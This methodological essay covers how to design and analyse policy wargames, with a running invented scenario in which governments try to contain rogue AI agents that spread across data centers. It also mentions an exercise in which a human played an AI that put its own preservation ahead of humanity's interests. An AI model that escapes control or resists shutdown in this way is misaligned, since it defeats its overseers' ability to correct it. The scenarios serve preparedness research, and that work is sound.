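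Davis traced the split to the 1950s, when writers on defense analysis wanted something more scientific than hand-waving. They preferred "closed" models, with no people in them, because anyone could reproduce the results. The Pentagon later standardized its scenarios and data sets, which gave policymakers reports with common assumptions and kept advocates of a weapon from quietly choosing assumptions that favored it. But the standard "data" ranged from facts to very uncertain guesses about what commanders would decide, and Davis thought the analysis of uncertainty had been seriously inadequate. Analysts also tended to look down on other approaches, such as commercial board games. He called the split between quantitative and qualitative work a bugaboo, because people can often put meaningful, if imprecise, numbers on "soft" phenomena.

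The usual definition supports counting games as models. Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, defines a war game as a warfare model or simulation. Rubel's reason is more philosophical: he adopts the view that all knowledge consists of simplified mental models, so games are not unusual in simplifying. A practical reason is that a designer who accepts that a game is a model has to write down its assumptions and expect people to challenge them. Rubel complained that wargamers have no accepted criteria for telling whether a game is fatally flawed, and that organizational politics too often decides whether a prominent game counts as a success.

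The other camp focuses on the players. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Story Right about Wargaming* describes wargames as a human activity whose advantage is the human element. It says analysts can study wargames, but not the way they would study radar data or a series of ship trials. It adds that real wars share the features that make games awkward to analyze, and people still try to understand wars. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, goes further and argues that even a language model able to mirror human decisions in a wargame would not capture how weird people are.

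Both sides seem right about different parts of the formula. The scenario and the rules of adjudication are a model in the ordinary sense, so the designer should state and vary their assumptions. The players are a small sample of people, and *B*ₖ is something researchers observe. Calling the whole game a model can mislead an analyst into reading one group's choice as what "officials" do in that case. But the difference between games and other models does not excuse leaving the umpire's assumptions unwritten.

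### Fixed or free adjudication

Under fixed adjudication, the designers write the rules before play. In the invented example, one rule might be that cutting a data center's links within 24 hours removes every copy inside it. The same move then has the same result in every run, which makes groups easier to compare. But the designers are assuming they know how the agents would respond to being cut off, and if they are wrong, every run will contain the same error.

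Under free adjudication, an umpire decides each result by judgment and can deal with moves that nobody foresaw. Designers who use it assume that the umpire is neutral and knows enough. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, rejects this assumption for novel problems, where people have little experience or data. He argues that the usual methods become unreliable for such problems, partly because designers treat adjudicators as impartial controllers when they are dominant players, and partly because designers make the players' decisions the main output of the game.

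Many practitioners defend that habit. *War Gaming Research Forum* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarizes a Naval War College forum on adjudication, where Pete Pellegrino told designers that it is a mistake to concentrate on the adjudicated result instead of the players' decisions. That is good advice for a game about how officials reason in the opening hours. It doesn't work for a game that compares isolation with containment, because the result depends on whether copies survive, and the umpire decides that. Even the players' later decisions respond to the umpire's earlier rulings.

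The forum also discussed a game in which the control staff's ruling may have produced the main result. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, had studied the records of Cold War games and found that senior American players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In one of the few games where nuclear weapons were used, the team playing the Soviet Union had submitted a preemptive strike as a contingency plan, and the control staff carried it out without giving the team the chance to issue the order. The players said afterward that they might not have used the weapons if they had had more time to discuss it. One participant in the forum thought the staff should have asked the team first, since it is "much easier to draft a contingent order than to actually give the order." An AI crisis game could easily go wrong in the same way. For example, the committee might write on day 1 that it will isolate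 the whole country if the agents reach a second data center, and the staff might later carry out that plan without asking.

Computers don't remove the problem. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a reply to critics of the Naval War College's methods, welcomes new technology but denies that more of it necessarily makes a game more rigorous. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* likewise expects human adjudicators to remain necessary, though with better tools. Burns and colleagues report that physical attacks are relatively easy to adjudicate, while designers lack rules or tables for the effect of information operations on public opinion. Most of what matters in an AI crisis is similarly hard to adjudicate. Using a language model as the adjudicator adds another difficulty if the same model also plays. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that the model's language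 then determines both what an actor attempts and what actually happens in the simulation.

For each important ruling, the umpire can write down the move, the result, the reason and the most plausible result they rejected. A second umpire then rules on the same move without seeing the first ruling. If one thinks that copies survive isolation on backup machines and the other doesn't, the designer has found an uncertain factor that is missing from X, and can use the other assumption in a later run. Adding an expert for an afternoon takes fewer resources than adding another dozen officials. Neither strategy's sponsor should be an umpire.

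### The case against control cells

Adjudication is usually the job of a control cell, staff who evaluate the players' moves and reject those they consider unrealistic. Bell and Bollfrass (2022), in *To Hell with the Cell*, want to get rid of the control cell. They accept that existing techniques work for military scenarios with fixed tools and a bounded problem, and say that the control cell enforces those boundaries. Real crises, they argue, are chaotic, unfold in several dimensions at once, and force people to decide under deep uncertainty. Players who practice within the boundaries are therefore preparing for a simpler problem than the one they will face.

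Their alternative is Red Horizon, a Harvard exercise about escalation on the Korean peninsula. According to Harvard's Davis Center, about seventy participants play leaders from the United States, China, Russia and NATO. They can act at any moment instead of submitting moves in phases, and their instructions mix political, organizational and personal goals. Much of what happens to them results from other participants' actions. In one session, players acting for Russian intelligence hacked American emails, a move that a cautious control cell might have disallowed.

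This is a fair criticism of many AI crisis games. If the committee wants to pay a foreign company to shut down its servers and the staff reply that this is outside the scenario, the staff have made an assumption about the world that probably nobody will write down. The staff should record every refused move and the reason for refusing it, and the designer can allow some of these moves in a later run.

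Still, a control cell both decides how other actors react and settles technical questions, and Red Horizon removes the need for only the first job. When one government deceives another, the participants playing the deceived government decide how to react. But they can't settle whether software survives a power cut, because that depends on physics and the design of the data center. Even in Red Horizon, participants watch their military units on a live screen, so some rule must determine where the units go. In the invented example, the companies and foreign governments could deal with one another freely, while an umpire ruled only on technical questions.

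Bell and Bollfrass also have teaching in mind, and comparing cases with their format would take a lot of work. Seventeen designers, writers and researchers prepared Red Horizon over a year, and another thirty specialists helped to run it. So much happens at once that two sessions will differ in many ways. One participant complained that the main issues "got lost in the weeds." That may be realistic, but it would make it very hard to tell what difference a shutdown procedure had made.

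### A scripted second turn or a branching one

The designers fixed the second turn of Robot Insurgency in advance. They therefore assumed, for the purposes of the game, that nothing the players recommended in the first week could have changed the situation much. This might be true of agents that had already spread worldwide, but it means the game can't be used to compare strategies, because isolation and containment would lead to the same situation on day 4.

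Scripts do make groups comparable. In the Hoover Institution's experimental series on cyber operations and nuclear stability, teams of four to six people act as a national security cabinet, and each team writes a response plan for the same two crises. If the plans differ, the researchers know that the story was not the reason. A script is the better choice for a claim about how officials respond to a given briefing.

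With branching, the next briefing depends on what the players did. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a version of this on a digital platform. In the traditional format, a facilitator delivers new information at set times. On the platform, an action by the trainees, such as entering a particular IP address, can trigger the next piece of information, so each team moves at its own pace. However, the exercise stalls if trainees skip a triggering action that the designer thought was obvious. A timed message can serve as a backup, but the staff should record that they used it.

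The number of branches also multiplies with each turn. Suppose that after each turn of the invented game, the agents have been stopped or are running in one data center, one country or worldwide, and essential services are either working or failing. That makes eight possible situations. To write a separate briefing for every possible history, a designer would need eight briefings for day 4 and 64 for day 10. If the briefing depends only on the current situation, eight per day are enough.

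The saving depends on assuming that the route to a situation doesn't matter. A committee that limited the agents to one country by lying to its allies would get the same day 10 briefing as one that kept its allies informed. Where using the same briefing seems wrong, the umpire can add a paragraph to it by hand and keep a copy. The designer can also test how much the branching matters by giving a few groups a briefing that doesn't follow from their moves. If their later advice is the same as everyone else's, a fixed script would have been good enough.

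### Who plays the AI

No one played the agents in Robot Insurgency, so the players had to guess what the agents wanted. The players told the organizers that they needed to better understand a rogue AI's motives and psychology in order to communicate with it, and Smith and colleagues list this among the key issues. Governments may well lack this expertise, but the request also reflected the designers' choice to keep the agents silent. Players who faced agents that made demands might have asked for negotiators or lawyers.

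Other designers have a person play the AI. Steven Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes playing the AI in an exercise based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. About a dozen people took part, and each half-hour round represented a few months. Adler rolled dice to determine his character's values and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own preservation ahead of what was right for humanity. He recognized that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than any of his.

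A human in this role therefore tends to understate what a very capable AI could do. If targeted containment fails against a clever person with a few minutes to think, that is some evidence that it would fail against such an AI, but success is only weak evidence that it would work. An umpire can overcorrect by granting whatever the AI player proposes, assuming that a superintelligence would have found a way. Containment will then fail every time, but only because of the umpire's assumption.

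The AI player's instructions should therefore deal separately with what the agents want, what they can do and what they know. If dice decide the goals, neither the player nor the designer can tilt them, but the same goal might come up in five of six runs. It is safer to choose the goals in advance and assign them to runs by lot. The designer can list the agents' abilities, such as copying themselves to a new data center once a day, for the umpire to refer to. To imitate an AI that predicts people well, the designer could let its player read the committee's orders before moving. This is a crude device, and the report on the game should mention it.

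The invented example has no factor for the agents' goals. Its designer could give the AI player the same instructions in every run, perhaps to keep as many copies running as possible and never to bargain. Any conclusion would then apply only to agents of that kind. The designer could instead make goals a fifth factor with three levels, raising the number of cases from 81 to 243.

### Whom to recruit

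Different people may play the same case very differently. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts how RAND's mathematicians and social scientists held rival "Cold War Games" in the early 1950s. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. Temperament or training may explain this, but the games also differed. The paper identifies the key difference as the greater realism of the social scientists' version, which engaged the players' emotions. Because both the players and the design differed, the outcomes alone can't show which mattered more.

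Players also care about their reputations. Several people at the Naval War College forum thought this might help explain the nuclear restraint Pauly found, because players did not want their peers to see them as warmongers after the game. Officials in an AI crisis game may hesitate to shut down half the country's data centers in front of colleagues for a similar reason. A real committee would feel some of that pressure too, so the effect isn't simply an error, but the committee would also feel the pressure of a real emergency.

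To recruit for Robot Insurgency, RAND started with officials whose offices were significantly involved in AI policy. It then added people from agencies whose work AGI might affect, people recommended by earlier invitees or RAND's own experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. This is a reasonable way to get the mixture of technical and nontechnical people RAND wanted, but it favors people who already consider the subject important. A real Principals Committee would include whoever held the offices at the time, and some of them might at first doubt that the agents existed.

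The outside analysts came from universities and think tanks, so the groups had no obvious representative of an AI company. That matters little for learning what officials want to know, but a great deal for judging targeted containment with developers, because half of that strategy is what the developers do. If an official plays the company's chief executive, the designer is assuming that officials know how such a company would behave when the government asks for access to its systems. A former security engineer from an AI company would be a better choice, and using two from different companies in separate runs would give some idea of how much the answer depends on the person.

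Before play, the organizers can ask participants about their relevant experience, how likely they think it is that people could contain such agents, and which strategy they would favor. If a group chooses isolation and most of its members already preferred it, the game contributed less to that choice than it seems. Burns and colleagues warn that surveys can bias which options players consider, so it is better to send the questions a few weeks early and mix them with other questions.

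The organizers should then randomly assign people to groups within each category. With eight officials, eight analysts and eight engineers, two groups would each get four of each. If the officials all played the case with a tested shutdown procedure and the analysts all played the one without it, nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from the procedure or the players. The senior officials should therefore be split between the groups, even though a single session would be easier to schedule and they like to meet one another.

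## Choosing the scenarios and the number of runs

A game is worth playing because of the officials who take part, but needing them makes it hard to repeat many times. Each run takes up a roomful of officials, while an exploratory study on a computer commonly uses hundreds or thousands of runs. The choice of cases and the number of groups that play each one limit what the game can show at least as much as the scenario does.

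### What a run costs

Girven reports that RAND's AI crisis games took 52 sessions and a little over 1,400 player-hours, which is about 27 player-hours per session, or 13 to 14 people for two hours. The invented containment game has 81 cases, so playing each once with a single strategy would take 81 × 27 = 2,187 player-hours at RAND's rate. RAND held roughly one session a week, so this would take more than a year and a half. Playing both isolation and containment in every case would take 162 runs and about 4,370 player-hours, not counting the time of facilitators, umpires and notetakers.

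Smaller groups reduce the player-hours needed for each run. Six players would need only 12 player-hours for a two-hour session, but half the seats on the committee would be empty. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used few players and long sessions for a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes runs that fitted into a day and could have as few as two to four outside participants. Four people playing for eight hours use 32 player-hours, not far from RAND's figure. Each turn covered three and a half days of fighting, so players couldn't adjust their second-day orders after seeing the first day's losses. The researchers accepted this because multi-day games would have taken too long to run 24 times.

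### Nine runs that cover every pair

In *Exploratory Analysis*, Davis recommends the statistical design of experiments for models with too many uncertain inputs to try every combination. Industrial engineers use this method to find good settings for a process. They run a small, structured set of trials, see which inputs matter and then choose the next set. Davis was writing about computer models, but each added input multiplies the combinations in a game too.

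One such design is an orthogonal array, a list of cases in which every pair of levels of any two factors appears equally often. For the invented example, nine runs are enough:

| Run | Attribution | Spread | Cooperation | Shutdown procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within hours | One data center | Full | Tested |
| 2 | Within hours | One country | Partial | None |
| 3 | Within hours | Worldwide | None | Draft |
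| 4 | Within days | One data center | Partial | Draft |
| 5 | Within days | One country | None | Tested |
| 6 | Within days | Worldwide | Full | None |
| 7 | Never | One data center | None | None |
| 8 | Never | One country | Full | Draft |
| 9 | Never | Worldwide | Partial | Tested |

In any two columns, each of the nine combinations of levels occurs exactly once. The nine runs take about 243 player-hours, a ninth of the time needed for the full set. If separate groups play every case with each strategy, the nine runs take about 486 player-hours.

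The array works well if each factor makes containment easier or harder by the same amount whatever the levels of the other factors. The analyst can then compare the three runs that have a tested procedure with the three that have none, because the levels of the other factors balance out. But factors may interact. For example, slow attribution might do little harm while the agents are in one data center but a great deal once they have spread worldwide. Four factors form six pairs, and the nine-run array can't separate the interaction within any pair from the effects of the other two factors.

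Suppose containment fails only in run 9, which has no attribution, worldwide spread, partial foreign cooperation and a tested procedure. Each of these conditions also appears in two other runs, where containment held. The nine results fit the theory that worldwide spread and no attribution together caused the failure, but they fit equally well the odd theory that a tested procedure backfires when foreign cooperation is partial. Most people would choose the first theory and would probably be right, but they would be relying on what they already believe about such crises.

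The array also contains only a third of the possible combinations of *three* levels, so it can easily miss a failure that needs three things to go wrong together. It doesn't include the worst of the 81 cases, in which the agents are worldwide, nobody knows who is responsible, no state helps and there is no shutdown procedure. The designer can add that case as a tenth run. An array of 27 runs contains every combination of three levels and separates the effect of each factor from the pairwise interactions, though it still can't separate some of those interactions from one another. It would take 729 player-hours.

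Before recruiting anyone, the designer should read the nine runs as stories to check that each is believable. In run 8, other states help fully although nobody ever learns who is responsible, and a diplomat might find that hard to believe. Dropping the run would unbalance the array, so it's better to find a version of the story that the diplomat accepts, or to redefine the levels.

### Latin hypercubes and deliberate searches

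Davis also mentions Latin hypercube sampling, which suits inputs that vary along a scale. For nine runs, the analyst divides each input's range into nine equal slices, takes one value from each slice and combines the values of different inputs at random. The game might then use nine different numbers of infected data centers instead of three levels of spread. This covers each range evenly, but it doesn't guarantee that every pair of levels appears. If the designer grouped each input's nine values into three levels, about two of the nine possible combinations for any two inputs would be missing on average. Such gaps hardly matter in a computer study with a thousand runs, but they do in a game with nine. Players are also unlikely to react differently to 40 infected data centers than to 45.

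A deliberate search for critical cases uses the result of each run to choose the next. The designer might first play containment in the case most favorable to it, and can stop if the strategy fails even there. If containment succeeds, the designer plays the worst case. If it fails in the worst case, the result must change somewhere between the two. The worst case is eight steps from the best, with each step making one factor worse by one level. The designer can play the case halfway along, then the one halfway along whichever half still contains the change, and so on. Three more runs find the step at which success turns into failure, for a total of five runs and 135 player-hours.

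This search takes few runs, but it assumes that making a factor worse never helps the strategy and that every group plays about equally well. One weak group at the halfway point would send the search in the wrong direction. The search also follows only one of the 2,520 orders in which the factors could get worse. The share of runs that ended in failure is meaningless, because the designer was looking for failures.

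The choice of method depends on the argument the designer settled on at the start. A search is the best way to find a case that refutes a general claim or makes a plan fail. An array is better for learning which factors matter, if the interactions between them are weak. Latin hypercube sampling is mostly useful for the computer models that can fill in unplayed cases.

### Repeating a case or changing it

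Several groups playing the same case show how much the result depends on the people. Changing the case is meant to show how much it depends on the assumptions. With one run per case, the two are mixed together. The result of a run can be written as

*y* = *m*(*x*) + *e*,

where *m*(*x*) is the average result if a great many groups played case *x*, and *e* is how far this group departed from that average, through skill, temperament or luck with the dice. Two single runs of different cases differ in both parts, and no calculation can divide the difference between them.

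In the earlier example, one group contained the agents in nine days with a drafted procedure and another in four days with a tested one. If results of groups playing the same case have a standard deviation of *σ* = 3 days, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of *σ*√2, or about 4.2 days, even if the procedure makes no difference. A five-day gap would then be unremarkable. If *r* groups play each case, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to *σ*√(2/*r*). With four groups per case, it is about 2.1 days, and a five-day gap would be fairly good evidence that the procedure matters. This single comparison takes eight runs, or 216 player-hours.

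The three runs of CSIS's base scenario show how large *e* can be. All three used the same assumptions, but US losses ranged from 168 to 372 aircraft. In one, the Chinese team never attacked the air bases in Japan. In a different run, a Chinese player tried to defend the mainland coast while invading and lost the whole invasion fleet in the first turn. Cancian and colleagues point out that anyone who had played only that game would have drawn a badly mistaken conclusion. They also give an example of two runs whose assumptions differed only in the competence of Taiwan's army. One group fired its missiles as fast as possible and the other saved them. An analyst comparing the runs could easily have concluded that Taiwanese competence affects missile use, when the real cause was the players' choices.

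An orthogonal array includes some repetition without extra runs, because each level of each factor appears in three runs. If there are no interactions, the comparison between two levels has a standard deviation of about 2.4 days, instead of 4.2 for a comparison between two single runs. But estimating the effects of the factors uses all nine results, leaving none to estimate *σ*. A sensible compromise is to play the nine cases once and have three more groups repeat one of them, for a total of 12 runs and 324 player-hours. The designer should choose the repeated case in advance, because repeating whichever case came out strangely would make groups look more variable than they are.

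RAND's published games mostly repeat the same scenario. Girven, for example, counts six runs of Two Moonshots. Repetition is useful for studying how officials reason when they hear a particular briefing. A designer with a question about a plan should vary the scenario in more of the runs.

### The chance of seeing a rare behavior

Some of the most interesting behavior in a game may be rare. Perhaps one committee in ten would try to make a secret deal with the agents. If each group does this with probability *p*, the chance that a given group doesn't is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *n* groups does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the behavior at least once is therefore

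1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At *p* = 0.1, this probability is 34 percent for four runs, the number Smith and colleagues had for Robot Insurgency. It is 65 percent for ten runs, the number on which Shenk and colleagues based their Viral Uplift report. It is about 99 percent for 43 runs, which would take about 1,160 player-hours.

A behavior can be common and still not appear in a small number of runs. By the same formula, a behavior that 53 percent of groups would show has a one-in-twenty chance of never appearing in four runs. With ten runs, the same chance applies to a behavior that 26 percent of groups would show. "No group proposed a secret deal" therefore describes only the groups that played, and a report should give the number of groups next to it.

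If the cases differ, so does *p*, and the analyst has to multiply the separate chances of not seeing the behavior. If, for example, officials would consider a deal only when the agents had spread worldwide, 43 runs with the agents in one data center would never show this behavior, but three runs in the nine-run array could.

All of this assumes that the groups are independent, meaning that what happens in one run doesn't change the chances in another. Sharing facilitators between groups can break this assumption. If half of all facilitators chair the meeting in a way that rules out a secret deal, and a fifth of the groups under other facilitators would try one, the overall rate is still one in ten. But if a single facilitator runs all ten sessions, the chance of seeing at least one attempt falls from 65 percent to 45 percent, because there is an even chance that the facilitator rules out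 a deal in every session. With two facilitators who run five sessions each, it is 56 percent.

Shared players and briefings cause a similar problem. Someone who plays twice brings ideas from the first group to the second. If every group reads that the agents have "refused all contact", that phrase may discourage all of them from considering a deal, no matter how many groups play. Designers also make later runs depend on earlier ones when they change the briefing after an interesting session.

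The CSIS invasion game had several of these links. A core group of players who had helped to design the game took part repeatedly, and each team of outsiders had a member of the project's staff as its operations officer. The researchers had good reason to use experienced players, who avoid elementary blunders and don't repeat strategies that have already failed. But Cancian and colleagues noticed that the core group tended to settle on what it believed were the best strategies for both sides, and they brought in outsiders partly to disrupt this. The 24 runs therefore provide less independent evidence about how people would play than 24 runs with no players in common.

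### The 24 runs of the Taiwan invasion game

Cancian and colleagues wanted to know whether a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would succeed in 2026, which assumptions mattered most and what losses each side would suffer. They identified 25 uncertain assumptions, which give 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, combinations if each has two values. They set every assumption to its most likely value, called this the base scenario and played it three times. In the other 21 runs, they changed one or more assumptions, chosen because they were very uncertain or likely to affect the outcome. The appendix lists 16 scenarios, 12 of which have only one run.

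Playing every combination of 25 assumptions with two values each would take more than 33.5 million games. The researchers give this as the number needed to vary the assumptions one by one, but that takes only 26 games, a base game and one for each assumption, which is two more than CSIS played. An orthogonal array would take 28. For each assumption, it would compare the 14 games that use one value with the 14 that use the other, whereas changing one assumption at a time compares one game with one.

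However, the array would have produced some strange wars. An average run would have departed from the base scenario in 12 or 13 ways at once, and in some runs Japan would have joined the war on the first day even though the scenario had Taiwan fighting alone. CSIS reasonably stayed closer to what its researchers thought likely, but this made the effects of many assumptions hard to separate.

The most careful comparison concerns the JASSM-ER, an American air-launched missile that might or might not be able to hit moving ships. The researchers recognized its importance only after several runs, and then varied whether it could, much as Davis recommends. In the base scenario, which was run three times, the missile works against ships. China was decisively defeated in two of those runs, and the third was a stalemate leaning against China. The appendix lists four runs in which the only change is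 that the missile doesn't work against ships, but the results chapter gives outcomes for only three: one decisive Chinese defeat and two stalemates leaning against China. This difference is almost no evidence that the missile affected the outcome. If the six results were divided at random into two sets of three, the first set would contain at least two decisive defeats half the time.

Judging from the inventory, the missile very probably does matter. In every run, the United States used up its entire stock of about 450 dedicated long-range anti-ship missiles within a week. It had thousands of JASSM-ERs, so whether they could hit ships was bound to affect how quickly China lost its fleet. Cancian and colleagues themselves warn against confusing what is learned from play with what the underlying models already imply.

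Other assumptions changed together. In all eight runs in which Taiwan's ground forces performed below par, Taiwan also reacted slowly to the landing, and the JASSM-ER couldn't hit ships. We therefore can't tell how much the army's weakness contributed to a bad result in those runs. A few comparisons are cleaner. For example, two runs place an American Marine regiment on Taiwan before the war, and three others use the same scenario without it.

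China had not won outright in any of the pessimistic runs, so the researchers worked out what it would need to defeat American forces. They concluded that China would have to keep both American fighters and American bombers out of the battle, and they built a scenario called Ragnarok in which Japan stays neutral and the United States can't use its bases there. China won, which shows that a Chinese victory is possible under these assumptions. But this was a single run, and the bombers were absent as well as the fighters, so the claim that Japanese bases are indispensable depends mainly on geography. Fighters flying from Guam could not reach Taiwan often enough to matter.

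The main finding is that an invasion is unlikely to succeed if four conditions hold: Taiwan resists, the United States joins within days and with full force, it can use its bases in Japan, and it has enough long-range anti-ship missiles. The runs support some of these conditions better than others. The first is an assumption of the game, since Taiwan resisted in all 24 runs because the researchers thought that nobody could usefully wargame an immediate surrender. The case for American intervention rests partly on one run in which Taiwan fought alone and its capital fell after ten weeks.

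The game is most convincing as a stress test. Eighteen of the 24 runs in the appendix used assumptions that were mostly worse for the defenders than the base scenario, and none of them ended in a clear Chinese victory within the three or four weeks that most runs covered. That is decent evidence that the result doesn't depend on one lucky assumption. But the runs can't show what percentage of real wars China would lose, because the researchers decided how many times to play each scenario. If they had played the Ragnarok scenario 20 times, China would probably have won most of those games. They say their results are neither predictions nor causal findings of the kind an experiment could give.

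The outcomes are also hard to count because the figures are inconsistent. The results chapter gives 19 pessimistic runs and two optimistic ones, but the appendix lists 18 and one, and the chapter classifies the outcomes of only 15 pessimistic runs. Listing each run's outcome in the appendix would have resolved this.

CSIS made its choice of cases easier to follow in a later game about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which it ran 26 times, according to its *Report Launch*. An excerpt from the study in Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a grid with a ladder of Chinese escalation along one side and one of American and Taiwanese escalation along the other. The researchers blacked out the cells in which one side was hopelessly outmatched and placed 21 runs in the rest, with some variation inside cells. A reader can see which combinations nobody played. But because those runs fixed each side's place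 on its ladder, they can't show whether leaders would have stopped there.

### An experiment on what players know about a rival's AI

The CSIS Futures Lab asked more narrowly whether players handle a crisis differently when they don't know how far a nuclear-armed rival relies on AI. Its report, *Algorithmic Stability*, covers two exercises from early 2023. The 29 players, all with at least ten years of experience in national security, advised the fictional Green State in a dispute with Purple State over a small ally of Green's. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups in separate rooms and gave both groups the same account of the crisis and the same military balance. Only the intelligence estimate differed, with one group learning about Purple's AI capabilities and the other being told that they were unknown.

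The players weren't told that Purple's moves were fixed in advance. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, with six levels each of diplomatic, informational, military and economic pressure. Purple then struck two bases in the allied state, and in the third round it attacked widely, hitting Green's early-warning radars and bomber airfields. Players recommended military responses, chose which part of Purple's command network to attack and rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

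The groups showed no statistically significant difference in their mix of diplomatic, economic and other measures, in how forceful their first responses were, in their choice of targets or in how they rated the nuclear risk in both later rounds. The exception was the military response in the third round, where the players who didn't know about Purple's AI acted more aggressively, though they stayed below the nuclear threshold. Some of them argued that escalating sharply would end the crisis sooner.

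Random assignment is an advantage over the Taiwan game. It makes it unlikely that the more aggressive players all ended up in one group by chance, though with 29 people this is far from impossible. The fixed script also ensured that both groups faced the same provocations. The third-round result is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about how uncertainty affects experienced people, and it deserves a larger test.

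The negative results are weaker than CSIS makes them sound. With 14 or 15 people in a group, a standard test is likely to detect only very large differences, such as 25 percent of players in one group and 75 percent in the other. In the first round, the group that knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest level of response ten times, while the other group chose it four times. The group that didn't know chose mid-level responses more often, by 23 to 14. CSIS found no significant difference in overall force, but these counts hardly show that knowing about the AI made no difference.

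The positive result could also be a false alarm, because CSIS reports at least six comparisons. If knowledge about AI had no effect and six comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5 percent threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. This is the detection formula with *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 6.

CSIS also argues that the results contradict the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The experiment couldn't test that view, because Purple had AI in both versions and escalated whatever the players did. Testing it would require a group whose rival had no AI, which CSIS proposes adding in future work.

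The number of independent observations may be much smaller than 29. Players made their own choices, but they discussed the crisis with everyone else in the room, so one persuasive colleague or facilitator could have swayed everyone there. If each exercise had one room for each briefing, there were four rooms. Even if both "unknown" rooms were more aggressive than both "known" rooms, that pattern would occur by chance one time in six. Splitting the same 29 people into ten groups of about three, each in its own room, would have given five rooms for each briefing. CSIS would have needed more facilitators and rooms, but no more of the players' time.

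## Combining games with computer models

Splitting players among more rooms gives a designer more observations, but not the thousands that a computer simulation can produce. *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming* explains that a simulation generates outcomes only from response options that its builders load beforehand, whereas human players think of new ones. The obvious way to combine the two is to have people supply options, reasons and reactions, and to use a computer model to vary the assumptions.

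A very small model shows how this could work in the invented containment game. Suppose the agents start in 40 data centers and the number of data centers hosting them doubles every two days. Targeted containment begins on day *d*, and from then on investigators find and shut down a share *s* of the hosts each day. The number left at the end of day 14 is

*N* = 40 × 2⁷ × (1 − *s*)¹⁴⁻ᵈ,

and containment works if *N* is below one. Investigators then have to find at least 48 percent of the hosts each day if they begin on day 1, 57 percent if they begin on day 4 and 88 percent if they begin on day 10.

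The equation doesn't show when a committee would begin, but groups of officials can give some idea. Suppose most groups wait until day 4, and one also asks cloud companies to stop opening new accounts, a move the analyst hadn't thought of. If the freeze lengthened the doubling time to four days from then on, investigators would need to find only 49 percent of the hosts a day. The analyst adds the freeze to the model and runs every combination of ten starting sizes, ten doubling times, ten search rates and three starting days, with and without the freeze. A laptop can run these 6,000 cases in seconds. Someone who knows how cloud companies work would still have to judge whether a freeze would slow the agents.

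### The game in Seoul

Davis's Korean study followed the same order, which he calls model-game-model. RAND and the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses had been jointly studying deterrence on the peninsula. Their first-year paper, *Deterrence and Stability for the Korean Peninsula*, drew on Cold War theory and described war, even limited nuclear war, as unlikely but imaginable.

As Davis describes it, the team began with a model based on theory, then designed a game around the qualitative matters that such a model might cover too narrowly: leaders' options, the criteria for judging them, and the uncertainties. The game, held in Seoul, confirmed many aspects of the model, and the team added the options and considerations that the model lacked. This completed one cycle, and Davis planned more. Later the same year, *Adding Shots on Target* (Bartels, 2017) mentioned a series of RAND workshops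 and games, probably the same project, that had gradually refined a model of Korean crisis stability.

The players' additions to the model are more convincing than their confirmation of it. A game designed from a model tends to use the same options and questions, so some agreement is expected. The game's design can't explain an option that the designers left out and the players raised anyway. One cycle also doesn't show how much is still missing. A team could count the new options that each game produces. If a second game with new players adds as many as the first did, the model isn't ready for thousands of runs.

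Bartels gives a more detailed example of what a game can add to a model. A RAND team had sketched a model of how a conflict in space might escalate. Before programming thousands of cases, the team had experts play a short manual game to check the model against human behavior. The team expected players to be more aggressive when they felt at a disadvantage, and players did keep escalating to look strong. They also took actions purely to signal their intentions. The model had no such actions, so the team decided to add them. The evidence for the expected aggression would be stronger if someone who didn't know the prediction had coded the notes, since people watching for aggression are likely to find it.

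Davis recommends the procedure when a model already captures a good deal of knowledge but may be too narrow. He thinks other approaches are more useful if no good model exists, if fresh ideas matter most, or if stakeholders must help build the model from the start. Davis (2022), in *An Analysis-Centric View of Wargaming, Modeling, Simulation, and Analysis*, again calls it only one way to connect games with analysis. AI crises will often meet all three of his conditions for using another approach. Nobody has a good model of how a cabinet would respond to runaway agents, and AI companies may distrust a model they didn't help build. It would usually make sense to hold a game first, build a small model from it and then test that model in another game. The spread of software through data centers is a possible exception, because engineers could model it before the first game.

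### Ivan, Sam and the automated war game

The idea of replacing players with software is much older than today's language models. The US Department of Defense had concluded that much analysis of nuclear strategy was shallow, and in 1979 it asked for a new approach. The same year, Brewer and Blair argued that computer simulations of crisis decisions might mislead policymakers because computers can't capture the complexity involved, as *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) recounts. RAND started work on automated war games in April 1980.

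In *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, Davis and Winnefeld (1983) complained that human war games were typically slow, undisciplined, impossible to reproduce and limited to a single scenario. Their center built a program for each role. Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union and Blue Agent for the United States, while Scenario Agent decided matters such as whether a third country would let a superpower use its bases. Force Agent tracked military units and computed the results of combat, which is an umpire's job in a human game. People could still take over any role.

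Before choosing a plan, Red Agent could run a smaller game to predict what Blue would do. Its model of Blue could be wrong, which let the researchers study how misjudgments lead to escalation. Because nobody knew how Soviet leaders would behave, the researchers planned several versions of them, called Ivan 1, Ivan 2 and so on, as well as several American Sams. An analyst could then swap one Ivan for another while keeping the military situation the same. In terms of the earlier formula for a game, the analyst would be deliberately varying *B*, the players' response, which nobody can do when the players are officials.

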